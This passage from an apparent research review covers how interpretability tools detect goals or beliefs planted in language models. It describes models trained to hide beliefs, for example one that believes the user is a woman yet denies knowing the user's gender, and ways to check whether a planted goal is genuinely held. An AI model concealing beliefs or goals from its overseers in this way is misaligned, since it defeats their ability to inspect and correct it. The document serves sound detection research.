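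Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They used seven methods to train three harmless habits, including a preference for Italian food, into small models, and adjusted the training so that the habits were about equally strong. Tools for reading a model's internals still worked much better on some versions than on others. The tools often did worst when the researchers had built the habit into the data for the model's original post-training, which is closer to how a goal might arise by accident.

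Zhong and colleagues reply that negative results would be informative even if their test is too easy. Their planted rules are simple and exact, so a tool that fails to find them is unlikely to find a real goal.

However, planting a goal can damage a model in ways that make the goal harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined some of the *Pando* models that had not been trained to give explanations. In the paper's example, a model trained to answer only "yes" or "no" gives no reason when asked for one. They retrained 80 models on the same rules with a gentler method, which restored much of the models' general ability. One tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words improved most on the models that recovered most. If a model with a planted goal fails an interview, it may therefore have lost conversational ability rather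 than lack self-knowledge.

A planted model also may not have the goal or belief that its developers intended. If researchers train a model to say that the sky is green, it may believe this, be lying, or have only learned a response. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of planted models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding.

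Cooney and colleagues then built models whose beliefs they could check. They trained one to believe that the user was a woman but to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate an English sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used feminine forms and wrote in its reasoning that the user was female. This is much better evidence of the model's belief than the denial alone, because the belief influences an unrelated task. Researchers could check a planted goal the same way, by testing whether it affects decisions unlike those in the training examples.

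Another response is to study models without deliberately planted behaviors. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 publicly available models that developers had fine-tuned for various purposes. They measured whether each model had become more or less willing to comply with harmful requests in 13 categories, then trained adapters to report these changes. The adapters also worked to some extent on models and categories they had not been trained on.

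In this design, researchers get the right answer by measuring the model after training, which is practical because compliance with harmful requests is fairly easy to score. Goals are harder to score. Researchers could estimate them from choices, as Plunkett and colleagues did for Jean Valjean's cereals, but then an apparent error in the model's self-report might be an error in the researchers' estimate.
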